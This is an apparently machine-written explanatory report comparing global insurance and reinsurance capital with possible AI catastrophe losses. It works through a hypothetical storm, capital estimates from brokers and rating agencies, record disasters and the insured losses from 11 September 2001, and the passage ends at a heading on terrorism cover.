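# Global Insurance and Reinsurance Capital Compared with Plausible AI Catastrophe Losses

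## How a catastrophe loss passes through insurers to the state

Property-casualty insurance covers damage to property and legal liability for harm to other people. Primary insurers sell it to households and businesses. They buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurers, and some also pass part of their risk to investors. Governments back all of them, sometimes under a law but often without one. Together, insurers, reinsurers, investors and governments have paid part of the cost of hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorist attacks for decades. Insurers and researchers now ask how much of the loss the same money would cover if an artificial intelligence system caused a disaster or helped someone cause one, such as a cyberattack on thousands of companies at once or the release of an engineered pathogen.

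Answering that requires comparing the money available with the size of the loss, but writers on either subject often use the same terms for different things. A hypothetical disaster is the easiest way to show how the meanings differ.

### Following a loss of 10 billion dollars

Suppose a storm destroys $9 billion of buildings, vehicles and goods in a coastal region, and the businesses it damages lose another $1 billion of trade while they are shut.

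Property owners bear the first part of the loss. Those without storm insurance lost $4 billion. The other $6 billion fell on people and firms with a policy, but a policy seldom pays for everything. The policyholder bears the first slice of each claim, called the deductible (or self-insured retention, if the policyholder also handles that slice). Deductibles come to $0.7 billion. Each policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay under it, and damage above the limits comes to $0.3 billion. Insurers owe the remaining $5 billion, which is the insured loss.

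Insurance can realistically cover about half of catastrophe losses in a good year. The reinsurer Swiss Re (2026), in its yearly *sigma* count of disasters, estimates that natural catastrophes cost $220 billion in 2025 and that 49% of this was insured, the highest share in its records. In emerging economies, 80 to 90% of such losses are typically uninsured.

Now suppose five primary insurers each owe $1 billion in claims. Each has a coverage tower, a stack of layers in which each layer starts paying when the one below is used up. The insurer pays the first $750 million and reinsurers pay the next $200 million. Across the five insurers, reinsurers pay $1 billion, a fifth of the insured loss. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* assumes the same long-term share for the group of reinsurers that S&P follows.

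The top $50 million of each tower comes from a catastrophe bond. Investors put the money into a trust at the start, and the insurer pays them a higher rate of interest than they would get elsewhere. If a disaster meets the terms of the bond, the investors lose some or all of their principal and the insurer uses it to pay claims. A reinsurer might be unable to pay, but the bond's cash is already in the trust. That security is expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report from a company that underwrites AI risks, with co-authors at insurers, universities and AI developers, estimates that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

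This leaves $5 billion with the owners. The government pays out $1.5 billion in relief, though no law requires it to. Trout and colleagues describe the state as the insurer of last resort in practice, though not in law, because no government can credibly promise beforehand to refuse help. A backstop, a government's formal promise to pay losses above a stated amount, plays no part in a storm of this size.

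| Who bears the loss | Amount | What the amount consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurers | $3.75 billion | The first $750 million of each insurer's claims |
| Reinsurers | $1.00 billion | The next $200 million |
| Catastrophe bond investors | $0.25 billion | The last $50 million |
| Government | $1.50 billion | Relief to owners |
| Owners | $3.50 billion | Uninsured damage, deductibles and damage above limits, after relief |
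| Total | $10.00 billion | |

These shares apply only to a storm of this size. If the storm causes $20 billion of damage and half is still insured, each insurer owes $2 billion. The reinsurers and bond investors still pay only a combined $250 million per insurer, the limit of their layers. Each insurer bears any loss above the top of the tower it bought, which leaves it with $1.75 billion. A storm twice as large therefore costs the primary insurers 2.3 times as much.

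### Premiums, reserves and capital

An insurer expects most of its claims. It sets premiums to cover them and holds reserves to pay them, including claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet. Reserves count as liabilities. Capital, which US insurers call policyholder surplus, is assets minus all liabilities, and it pays the claims that nobody foresaw. Regulators set a minimum for capital. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules and comparable regimes, Trout and colleagues explain, this minimum is usually based on the loss an insurer would suffer in the worst year out of 200.

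Premiums alone could not cover a catastrophe loss. For each $100 of homeowners' premium between 2021 and 2025, US insurers spent about $75 on claims and the cost of settling them, $13 on commission and $13 on administration, according to Swiss Re. This left them roughly a dollar short, with no surplus from those years to set aside for a bad one. The Los Angeles wildfires of 2025 caused a loss of about $40 billion in neighbourhoods whose owners paid roughly $2 billion a year in homeowners' premiums, or about twenty years' worth of premiums.

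Each of the five invented insurers starts the year with $2 billion of capital and has included $250 million for storm claims in its premiums. The $10 billion storm costs each of them $750 million after reinsurance. Premiums cover $250 million of that and capital covers the other $500 million, so each insurer ends the year with $1.5 billion of capital to support all the other policies it has sold.

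### Why a shared cause needs more capital

The capital needed to cover a risk depends more on whether claims arrive together than on the average claim. Insurers use "accumulation" to mean many policies incurring losses from the same cause at the same time.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance in any year of a claim for the full amount. It should expect an average of ten claims a year, or $10 million, whether or not anything connects the policies.

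If the policies are independent, like house fires in different towns, the yearly number of claims follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. More than 19 claims will occur in fewer than one year in 200, so the insurer needs $19 million to meet the one-in-200 yardstick. Premiums bring in $10 million, and the other $9 million must come from capital.

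If all 1,000 policyholders instead depend on one piece of software that fails in one year out of 100 and takes them all down, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $1 billion in the other. The one-in-200 loss is then the full $1 billion, and the capital required is $990 million.

| | Independent policies | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
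| Claims at the one-in-200 level | $19 million | $1,000 million |
| Capital needed | $9 million | $990 million |
| Premium per policy if investors want 8% a year on the capital | $10,720 | $89,200 |

Insurers turn such risks away because few firms would pay the premium in the last row. It comes to $89,200 a year, before the insurer's expenses, for $1 million of cover against an event that happens once a century.

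Reinsurers reduce the problem by spreading their capital over unrelated disasters. The same billion dollars can back insurance for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, because both are unlikely to strike in the same year. This works less well when a single cause can produce losses in many places at once. By Trout and colleagues' count, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of AI deployments, so a defect in one company's model could affect policyholders across many countries and many kinds of insurance on the same day.

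A test based on the worst year in 200 also leaves out rarer losses. If the shared software failed once in 250 years instead of once in 100, the worst year in 200 would contain no claims, and on this test alone the insurer would need no capital against a $1 billion loss.

### Four measures of one loss

The economic loss is the total cost of an event to everyone, insured or not. Definitions vary, so each figure needs a note of what it includes. Swiss Re counts property damage and the business interruption it directly causes, but not suppliers' lost earnings, any shortfall in national output or harms such as a worse quality of life. By that definition, the hypothetical storm cost $10 billion.

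Direct damage is a narrower measure that covers destroyed property, injury, death, theft and repair, but not later lost output. For the storm it is $9 billion. Some estimates include a money value for each life lost, and in a disaster that kills many people, these values can exceed all the other losses combined.

The insured loss was $5 billion. Published totals of insured losses can be smaller than what insurers owe, because Swiss Re leaves out life insurance and liability claims. It accepts that omitting liability understates the cost of man-made disasters. This matters more for AI than for storms, because Trout and colleagues place most of insurers' present exposure to AI agents in cyber cover, general liability, directors' and officers' liability and professional liability. A count built for property damage might therefore leave out much of a future AI loss.

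The fourth measure, GDP at risk, is how far output would fall short of a baseline forecast over a stated period, often five years, if a scenario occurred. Suppose the storm region produces $4 billion less over five years than forecasters had expected. Adding that to the $10 billion would be a mistake because output is a yearly flow while buildings are a stock of wealth, rebuilding raises measured output, and the economic loss already includes the $1 billion of interrupted trade.

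The gap between direct damage and lost output can still be large. Trout and colleagues put the total loss from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, or about 2.7 times the direct damage of $14 billion in loss of life and $42 billion in loss of property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, which changed how consumers behaved. In the same report, they warn that an AI disaster with some $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, a multiple of twenty or more. That estimate assumes that insurers pull out, companies stop adopting AI and investors flee. The 2001 attacks are decent evidence that total losses can be a multiple of direct damage, but not that the multiple is anywhere near twenty. In either case, insurers would owe little of the lost output, since an ordinary property policy does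 not cover an airline's lost sales when people become afraid to fly.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Insurers have a low threshold for calling an event a catastrophe. Verisk, a data company whose PCS unit keeps the US industry's register of disasters, gives an event a catastrophe number once insured property losses pass $25 million and many policyholders and insurers are involved. For cyber events its threshold is $250 million, including claims under policies that neither mention nor price cyberattacks, which insurers call silent cover. For 2025, Swiss Re's threshold was $68.1 million of insured loss for most kinds of event, $136.3 million of economic loss, or 20 people dead or missing, among other criteria, and 280 events qualified. Trout and colleagues say the industry ordinarily uses "catastrophe" for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

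California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

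In autumn 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill with the same two numbers among members of Congress. According to a Politico report cited in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent, and only if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals. It adds that no incident disclosed so far by the leading AI companies has caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths.

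An event can be a catastrophe for insurers but not under the law, or the reverse. If a faulty update to a widely used model stopped work at thousands of companies and cost them $8 billion in lost trade, insurers would face one of the worst accumulations of claims they have known, but SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the event because the model had done none of the things the law lists. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the event would meet the law's threshold, but insurers might owe relatively little.

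AI researchers often use "catastrophe" to mean something much larger, harm to a whole society. Trout and colleagues call these societal-scale risks and suggest $50 billion of losses as a rule of thumb, though elsewhere in the report they refer to direct losses in the hundreds of billions. Their examples include collapsing infrastructure, war, a terrorist attack with a pathogen and, at the extreme, human extinction, which no institution can insure. They judge that private insurers could absorb a loss in the low tens of billions under strain, and that governments would have to supply most of the money for larger losses.

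### The size at which each payer runs out

For the invented storm, that boundary is a loss of $25 billion. Each of the five insurers then owes $2.5 billion, which it pays with $250 million from its tower, $250 million from premiums and its entire $2 billion of capital. Any larger loss would leave some policyholders partly unpaid. The reinsurers and bond investors had already paid all they owed when the loss reached $10 billion. The state had promised nothing, but it faces appeals for help from the owners of everything the insurers did not cover.

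Real insurers are harder to assess. Their capital also backs all their other policies, so their capacity, the amount they could or would pay for one event, is smaller than their capital. There has also not yet been a large AI loss from which to estimate claims. But the task is still to calculate how large a loss caused by AI would exceed the means of private insurers, and how large a loss would exceed those of governments.

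## How much capital insurers and reinsurers hold

In mid-2026, property-casualty insurers in the United States held about $1.3 trillion of capital. Reinsurers worldwide held $0.7 trillion to $0.8 trillion, depending on the estimate. A rough estimate for all property-casualty insurers worldwide is $2 trillion to $3 trillion, but there is no reliable total, partly because they report capital under different national rules. Insurers already need most of this capital to back the policies they have sold.

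### Three estimates of reinsurance capital

The best-known totals come from reinsurance brokers, who arrange cover between insurers and reinsurers. One of them, Aon, put global reinsurer capital at a record $800 billion on 30 June 2026 (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Alternative capital made up $144.5 billion of this, and traditional capital, which is the reinsurance companies' own equity, made up the other $655.5 billion.

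Aon's *Snapshot Guide of the Reinsurance Renewal* (2025) puts alternative capital a year earlier at $121 billion, including $54 billion in catastrophe bonds and $17 billion in sidecars. A sidecar is a company that investors fund to take a fixed share of one reinsurer's premiums and claims. Much of the rest was collateralised reinsurance, in which investors deposit the maximum they could owe in advance. This money pays only for the risks specified in its contracts, mostly hurricanes, earthquakes and other property disasters.

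Another broker, Gallagher Re (2026), counted $688 billion of "dedicated" reinsurance capital on the same date. Mixides (2026) reports in *Dedicated reinsurance capital expected to hit record $705bn in 2026* that AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, and the broker Guy Carpenter jointly counted $663 billion at the end of 2025 and expect $705 billion by the end of 2026.

| Estimate | Date | Traditional | Alternative | Total |
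|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | June 2026 | $655.5 billion | $144.5 billion | $800 billion |
| Gallagher Re | June 2026 | $541 billion | $147 billion | $688 billion |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter | December 2025 | $540 billion | $123 billion | $663 billion |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter, projected | December 2026 | $575 billion | $130 billion | $705 billion |

Aon's and Gallagher Re's figures for alternative capital are within $3 billion of each other, even though Gallagher Re leaves out investors' money behind life, health and mortgage risks. The $112 billion gap between their totals comes entirely from traditional capital, where Aon's figure is $114.5 billion higher. The most likely reason is that Gallagher Re tries to count only capital dedicated to reinsurance. Aon works from the financial statements of reinsurance companies, many of which also sell insurance directly to businesses and households,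 so its figure includes capital that supports ordinary factory or motor policies. According to Global Reinsurance (2026), AM Best found that reinsurance made up only 46.1% of the business of the 50 largest reinsurers in 2024, compared with 68% among the companies it assessed in 2004.

These totals depend heavily on how capital is defined. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2025) put the total at $805 billion in June 2025, up 4.8% in six months, which implies about $768 billion at the end of 2024. The next edition put it at $648 billion in December 2025, up 11% in a year, which implies about $584 billion at the end of 2024. The second estimate for the end of 2024 is nearly a quarter lower than the first, apparently because Gallagher Re adopted a narrower definition.

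The narrower figure better indicates how much money supports reinsurance contracts. Aon's is better for tracking the trend, because Aon has published a consistent series since 2016. Both figures predate the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026 and Hurricane Lala in August, which S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) lists among the year's reminders that very large losses can still happen.

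### Insurers in the United States and elsewhere

Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026) gives the latest US figure, a policyholder surplus of $1.30 trillion in June 2026, up from $1.13 trillion a year before. The figure covers private insurers based in the United States, including reinsurers and the US subsidiaries of foreign groups. It excludes foreign insurers, state workers' compensation funds, insurers of last resort and the federal flood insurance programme.

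The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports a similar figure of $1.27 trillion for the end of 2025 in *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). This figure is adjusted for "stacking", which occurs when one insurer owns another. If a parent has $10 billion of surplus, including a $3 billion stake in a subsidiary insurer, adding the two companies' accounts gives $13 billion, but the group has only $10 billion to pay claims.

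A world estimate has to start from the US data and rely on two assumptions:

1. US insurers had $1.27 trillion of surplus and wrote $977 billion of premiums in 2025, after reinsurance. That is $1.30 of capital for each dollar of premium.
2. Assume that the United States writes between 40% and 50% of the world's property-casualty premiums. Insurers elsewhere then write between $977 billion and $1,465 billion.
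3. Assume that insurers elsewhere hold at least half as much capital per dollar of premium as US insurers, and at most the same amount. Their capital is then between $0.6 trillion and $1.9 trillion.
4. Adding the US surplus gives a world total of between $1.9 trillion and $3.2 trillion.

The percentages in steps 2 and 3 are judgements and could be wrong, but the reinsurance figures offer a check on the result. AM Best's $540 billion of traditional reinsurance capital includes at most about $475 billion held outside the specialist US reinsurers. If the world total were only $1.9 trillion, this could leave as little as $160 billion for all primary insurers in Europe, Asia and the rest of the world combined. That looks too small, since insurers in the United Kingdom and Gibraltar alone wrote £67 billion of premiums in 2025, according to Milliman's *Analysing 2025 Solvency and Financial Condition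 Reports (SFCRs) of non-life insurers* (2026). A world total of $2 trillion to $3 trillion is therefore more plausible. Alternative capital would add less than $150 billion.

### Why the totals cannot simply be added

Adding Verisk's $1.30 trillion to Aon's $800 billion gives $2.1 trillion, but this counts some capital twice. Verisk's total includes the US subsidiaries of European reinsurers, and Aon's total includes the same capital as part of the parent companies' equity.

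The NAIC's report allows a rough estimate of the overlap. It identifies 21 US insurers whose main business is reinsurance, with $66.5 billion of surplus in total. They wrote 51.5% of the reinsurance that US companies sold to insurers outside their own groups. If the companies that wrote the rest hold the same amount of surplus per dollar of reinsurance, about $130 billion of US surplus supports reinsurance. The overlap with Aon's total could be larger if Aon includes capital that those companies use for primary insurance.

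Many groups sell both insurance and reinsurance. ECO's *Munich Re e Swiss Re mantêm liderança no resseguro mundial* (2026) reports a ranking of the 25 largest reinsurers by premium that includes arms of Berkshire Hathaway, Allianz, Mapfre and Liberty Mutual, groups that also sell primary insurance. Companies also reinsure others in their own group. Of the $898 billion of reinsurance premiums that US insurers took in during 2025, 89% came from companies in the same group, according to the NAIC. These contracts move risk between subsidiaries without bringing in outside money.

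Life insurers' capital is a separate pool. NAIC's *P&C, Title, Life, and Health Industry Snapshots* (2026) reports life insurers as a separate industry, with $731 billion of premiums and deposits in the first half of 2026. Their capital protects holders of life policies and annuities if deaths or investment returns differ from what the insurer expected. A factory owner with a fire policy has no claim on it, even if the fire insurer and a life insurer have the same parent company.

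Several of the largest reinsurers cover life risks as well as property and liability risks. Munich Re, Swiss Re, Hannover Re and SCOR appear in both S&P's main group and its list of life reinsurers, and each company's shareholders' equity supports both businesses. Life claims in a pandemic could therefore reduce the capital available to pay property and liability claims.

### What the capital already supports

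Reserves are estimates, and capital must cover any shortfall. US property-casualty insurers held $1.03 trillion of reserves at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC, so a 10% shortfall would cost them $103 billion, or about 8% of their surplus. In 2025 they found that they had set aside $20 billion too much for earlier years overall, but $7.3 billion too little for the largest class of general liability insurance, one of the kinds of cover exposed to AI claims.

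Capital also covers losses on the policies that insurers are selling now. In five of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, US insurers spent more on claims and expenses than they earned in premiums. Their surplus grew by 72% between 2016 and 2025 while their annual premiums grew by 82%, so despite record capital, they ended the period with slightly less capital for each dollar of premium.

Regulators and rating agencies determine how much of their capital insurers can spend without getting into trouble. European law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, and they usually hold more. The actuarial firm Milliman found that a sample of non-life insurers in Luxembourg held 212% of the requirement at the end of 2025. At that ratio, an insurer with $2 billion of capital would have $1.06 billion more than the $0.94 billion its regulator requires.

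Little of that $1.06 billion is free to spend, because customers want an insurer with a strong credit rating. S&P's most demanding test checks whether an insurer has enough capital at a confidence level of 99.99%, meaning enough for all but the worst outcome in 10,000. In August 2025, S&P upgraded the insurer Ascot partly because its capital was well above this level. In July 2026, it raised its assessment of Munich Re's capital and earnings to "excellent". A reinsurer that used up such a margin on one disaster would still be solvent, but its rating could be cut and its clients could then leave.

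### How much of the capital is spare

Reinsurers have a modest surplus under S&P's strictest test, the 99.99% requirement. S&P found that the capital of the 20 reinsurers it follows exceeded this requirement by 11% in 2025, up from 10% in 2024. If the same were true of all the traditional capital that AM Best counts, about $55 billion of the $540 billion would be surplus.

AM Best's own measure gives a larger estimate of spare capital. Traditional reinsurers were using 77% of their capital at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Reinsurance capital to hit new record US$705bn later this year* (2026). The unused 23% is about $125 billion. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $75 billion, so estimated spare capital rose by two-thirds in a year with few large claims.

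S&P also estimates that reinsurers could probably withstand a disaster with more than $300 billion of insured losses across the industry without dropping below its strictest standard. The 20 reinsurers in S&P's group would pay about $60 billion of that, based on their long-term share of about 20%. S&P calculates that in a severe stress scenario the group has a buffer of $73 billion before its capital is depleted, assuming normal investment returns and no payments to shareholders. The group earned more than $50 billion of net income in 2025 and returned more than $20 billion to shareholders.

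Gallagher Re estimates that the reinsurance sector could absorb an insured loss of $50 billion to $75 billion, on top of the usual disasters in the second half of 2026, and still earn the return its shareholders require (Wells 2026, *Reinsurance industry remains in a position of ‘exceptional’ financial strength*). A loss of that size would reduce profits rather than consume spare capital.

The rating agencies' figures suggest that reinsurers have between $55 billion and $125 billion of excess capital, or roughly 10% to 23% of their traditional capital. If the same share of US insurers' surplus were excess, they would have between $130 billion and $300 billion to spare. This estimate is much less reliable because primary insurers carry a different mix of risks and some of the money is counted in both ranges.

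AM Best notes that large reinsurers now have several uses for excess capital besides selling more disaster cover, including acquisitions, primary insurance and payments to shareholders. A reinsurer with excess capital will therefore not necessarily offer more cover, especially for a risk as unfamiliar as AI.

### How capital fell by $100 billion in 2022

Aon's series shows how much capital can change in a few years. The last column is the sector's combined ratio, its claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums. Above 100%, reinsurers lose money on their contracts before counting investment income.

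| Date | Traditional ($ billion) | Alternative ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 514 | 81 | 595 | 93.6% |
| 2017 | 516 | 89 | 605 | 106.6% |
| 2018 | 488 | 97 | 585 | 99.1% |
| 2019 | 530 | 95 | 625 | 100.2% |
| 2020 | 556 | 94 | 650 | 103.3% |
| 2021 | 579 | 96 | 675 | 96.3% |
| 2022 | 482 | 93 | 575 | 96.2% |
| 2023 | 562 | 108 | 670 | 90.3% |
| 2024 | 600 | 115 | 715 | 91.3% |
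| June 2025 | 614 | 121 | 735 | 94.8% |
| June 2026 | 655.5 | 144.5 | 800 | 85.4% |

The total grew by about a third between 2016 and June 2026. Growth was slower at the end of that period, with $15 billion added in the first half of 2026, according to *Aon sees ‘more flexible’ reinsurance market in 2027 as capital hits $800bn* (Wells, 2026).

Reinsurers' capital doesn't simply follow disaster claims. In 2017 reinsurers spent $106.60 for every $100 of premium, but their capital rose by $10 billion. In 2022 they spent $96.20 per $100 and earned a 5.2% return on equity, yet their capital fell by $100 billion, or 15%.

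Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, but natural catastrophes cost S&P's group of reinsurers about the same share of premiums that year (8.9%) as in 2021 (9.0%), when Aon's total for reinsurer capital rose by $25 billion.

Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurers rebuild*, citing Gallagher Re's analysis, attributes the fall to investments. Reinsurers keep most of their money in bonds, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Suppose a reinsurer owns a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays $2 a year. If new bonds start to pay $4, the old bond's price falls to about $84. The reinsurer's assets shrink by about $16 even if it has no claims to pay. If it can hold the bond until it matures, it still gets the $100 back, which is one reason capital recovered quickly. By the end of 2023 Aon's total was back to $670 billion, helped by a 17.6% return on equity.

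The same thing happened to US insurers on a smaller scale. They made a profit of $38.7 billion in 2022, but their surplus fell by $77 billion, or 7%. In the first half of that year alone, they recorded $122 billion of unrealised losses on investments.

These paper losses matter most when an insurer has to sell assets to pay claims. The NAIC's figures imply that US property-casualty insurers have about $3.1 trillion of cash and investments, with 49% in bonds and 18% in shares of unaffiliated companies. A 20% fall in the price of those shares would cost them about $110 billion, or 9% of their surplus. Another 15% is in shares of affiliated companies, which would be hard to sell quickly. Trout and colleagues describe an AI disaster in which investors flee, so share prices could fall in the same weeks that policyholders file claims.

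## What the largest insured disasters cost

Hurricane Katrina, in 2005, cost insurers more than any other single disaster. Swiss Re estimates the loss at roughly $105 billion in 2024 prices (Araullo 2026, *Reinsurance market would need historic losses to budge, Gallagher Re says*). That is about 8% of the capital that US property-casualty insurers hold today, but it was a larger share in 2005, when insurers had much less capital.

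### Record losses in 2024 prices

| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured loss as a share of US insurers' capital at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | $60 billion | $35 billion | 10% |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $140 billion, with lost output | $58 billion | 11% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $200 billion | $105 billion | 10% to 17% |
| Japan earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | $300 billion | $50 billion | Not comparable |
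| Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, 2017 | $340 billion | $120 billion | 13% |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | $120 billion | $60 billion | 5% |
| Los Angeles wildfires, 2025 | $56 billion | $39 billion | 4% |

The economic losses for the hurricanes are the US National Hurricane Center's damage estimates, adjusted for consumer prices. The economic loss for the fires comes from Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century* (2026), which put it at $58 billion and the insured loss at $41 billion in 2025 prices, close to Swiss Re's $40 billion. The insured losses for Andrew, Japan, the 2017 hurricanes and Ian are rounded industry estimates and could be wrong by 10% or more. The last column compares each loss, in the dollars of its time, with US insurers' surplus shortly before the event. The 2001 figure in that column leaves out life insurance claims.

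Katrina's loss is shown as a range because the estimates cover different things. *Terrorism Risk* (Hartwig and Wilkinson, 2011), a paper for the Insurance Information Institute, a US industry body, reports that insurers paid more than $40 billion in claims (about $64 billion in 2024 prices). Swiss Re's higher figure probably includes payments by the federal flood insurance programme, which did not come out of private insurers' capital.

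By this measure, no event has cost more than about a sixth of US insurers' capital. Their actual losses were smaller, because foreign reinsurers paid part of every loss in the table. Capital has also grown so much that the costliest wildfires on record cost only 4% of it.

Adjusting for consumer prices understates what an old disaster would cost today, because there is now more property in its path. According to Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025), property values in the countries it models grew about 7% a year between 2020 and 2024. New construction accounted for 2.8 percentage points of that growth and rising prices for most of the rest. A repeat of Hurricane Andrew would therefore cost insurers considerably more than $35 billion.

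The insured share of a loss depends on the kind of damage as much as on its size. Hurricane Helene in 2024 caused $75 billion of economic loss, and insurers owed $18 billion of it. Hurricane Milton, a few weeks later, caused $35 billion, and insurers owed $20 billion. Verisk explains that Milton was mostly a windstorm in Florida, where property owners expect hurricanes and buy cover, whereas Helene flooded places such as western North Carolina, where few people had flood insurance. The Japanese earthquake was the extreme case, with about one and a half times Katrina's economic loss but only half its insured loss.

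### What "one year in 200" means

Future losses could exceed the worst on record, so insurers also use simulations. European capital rules use the one-in-200-year loss, which is the amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding in any given year. The chance of exceeding it at least once is about 5% over ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰), 22% over fifty years and 63% over two hundred years.

Insurance records don't cover thousands of comparable years, so modelling companies simulate them. A modeller might simulate next year 10,000 times, with different storms, earthquakes and fires each time, and add up the insured losses in each version. The 50th largest total is roughly the one-in-200 loss. That figure would be the same whether the 49 larger totals were slightly larger or several times larger.

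| Natural catastrophe losses worldwide | Insured loss in a year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Trend for 2026 | $148 billion | Swiss Re |
| Average year | $152 billion | Verisk |
| One year in 10 | $320 billion | Swiss Re |
| One year in 20 | $274 billion | Verisk |
| One year in 100 | $425 billion | Verisk |
| One year in 200 | About $500 billion | Interpolated from Verisk |
| One year in 250 | $521 billion | Verisk |

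These are annual totals for all disasters, so they are not directly comparable with the single events above. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) calls its $320 billion a "peak year loss scenario", meaning a year at least one standard deviation above the long-term trend. The last actual peak year was 2017, when three hurricanes struck in under a month and insured losses came to less than $200 billion in 2025 prices. The industry has therefore never paid for a year like those in the lower half of the table. Reinsurers do not budget for such a year either. According to S&P Global Ratings, the reinsurers it follows have budgeted about $21 billion for natural catastrophes in 2026, which implies an industry loss of about $105 billion, less than in an average year.

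Swiss Re's loss for one year in 10 is larger than Verisk's for one year in 20, which is impossible if both are right. The two companies use different models and may cover different risks, but a gap this large shows how uncertain the estimates are, even for hurricanes and earthquakes, which are among the best-studied risks in insurance. Verisk's own estimates have also risen, from $274 billion for the one-in-100 loss in 2020 to the same amount for the one-in-20 loss five years later. It attributes the increase to more valuable property, new models for more regions, better data and revised views of the risk.

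### The claims from 11 September 2001

Before 2001, insurers had almost no experience of large man-made losses. The largest insured losses were $775 million from the 1992 Los Angeles riots and $510 million from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, according to Insurance Journal (2001). *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting*, a paper on terrorism insurance, notes that insurers invested heavily in measuring natural catastrophe risk after Hurricane Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake, but the next great loss was man-made.

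On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon, and a fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed 2,976 people, not counting the hijackers. They destroyed or badly damaged 31 million square feet of offices, 26% of the office space in lower Manhattan, according to an August 2002 article by Hartwig (2021), then the Insurance Information Institute's chief economist.

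Insurers owed about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, around 42 times the loss from the riots. The table shows the Institute's first-year estimate, as reported by Canadian Underwriter, and the later estimate in Hartwig and Wilkinson's paper.

| Kind of cover | First-year estimate | Estimate in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Property other than the twin towers | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
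| The twin towers | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Other liability | $10.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Workers' compensation | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Life | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Event cancellation | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Aircraft | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $40.2 billion | $32.5 billion (parts rounded) |

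The twin towers accounted for only 11% of the final insured loss from the September 11 attacks. Insurers paid businesses about three times as much for lost trade as they paid for the towers. They had treated most of the kinds of cover that paid out as unrelated. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, suffered its largest single loss and says nobody had expected aviation and fine art policies to produce major claims at the same time as property and liability policies. Life, disability and workers' compensation insurers had never had a catastrophe before, according to Hartwig. An insurer that had limited its exposure to any one building could still have insured the building, its tenants' trade, their employees and the aircraft that hit it.

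The estimates also took a long time to settle. Late in 2001 they ranged from $25 billion to $70 billion. Early counts put deaths at the World Trade Center at 6,500, more than twice the true number, which is one reason the life insurance estimate later fell. Liability was the hardest part to estimate, with a range of $5 billion to $20 billion in 2002, and its estimate fell the most. A federal fund that compensated victims helped keep liability down, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* says it relieved airlines and their insurers of billions of dollars in liability.

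US property-casualty insurers had $298.2 billion of surplus on 30 June 2001, so the loss excluding life insurance came to about 11% of it. Hartwig called the surplus figure "illusory" because much of it belonged to companies that mainly insured homes and cars. State Farm alone had $38 billion, none of which was available for claims on office towers. He estimated that only $100 billion backed the commercial policies that terrorists were likely to hit. The loss was almost a third of that capital, though reinsurers, many of them foreign, paid a large part of it. Hartwig's employer was arguing for federal help, which gave it a reason to prefer the smaller figure. His general point still holds, because a claim falls on the company that wrote the policy, and other insurers' capital helps only if they reinsured it.

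Insurers did not try to avoid paying for the September 11 attacks by invoking the exclusion for acts of war, which was in almost every property policy. President Bush repeatedly described the attacks as an act of war, but insurers concluded within days that the exclusion would probably fail in court, partly because the United States was not at war with any country that morning. They also had years to pay the claims. The consulting firm A. T. Kearney expected them to pay 15% in 2001, 35% in 2002 and the rest later.

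### Terrorism cover after the attacks

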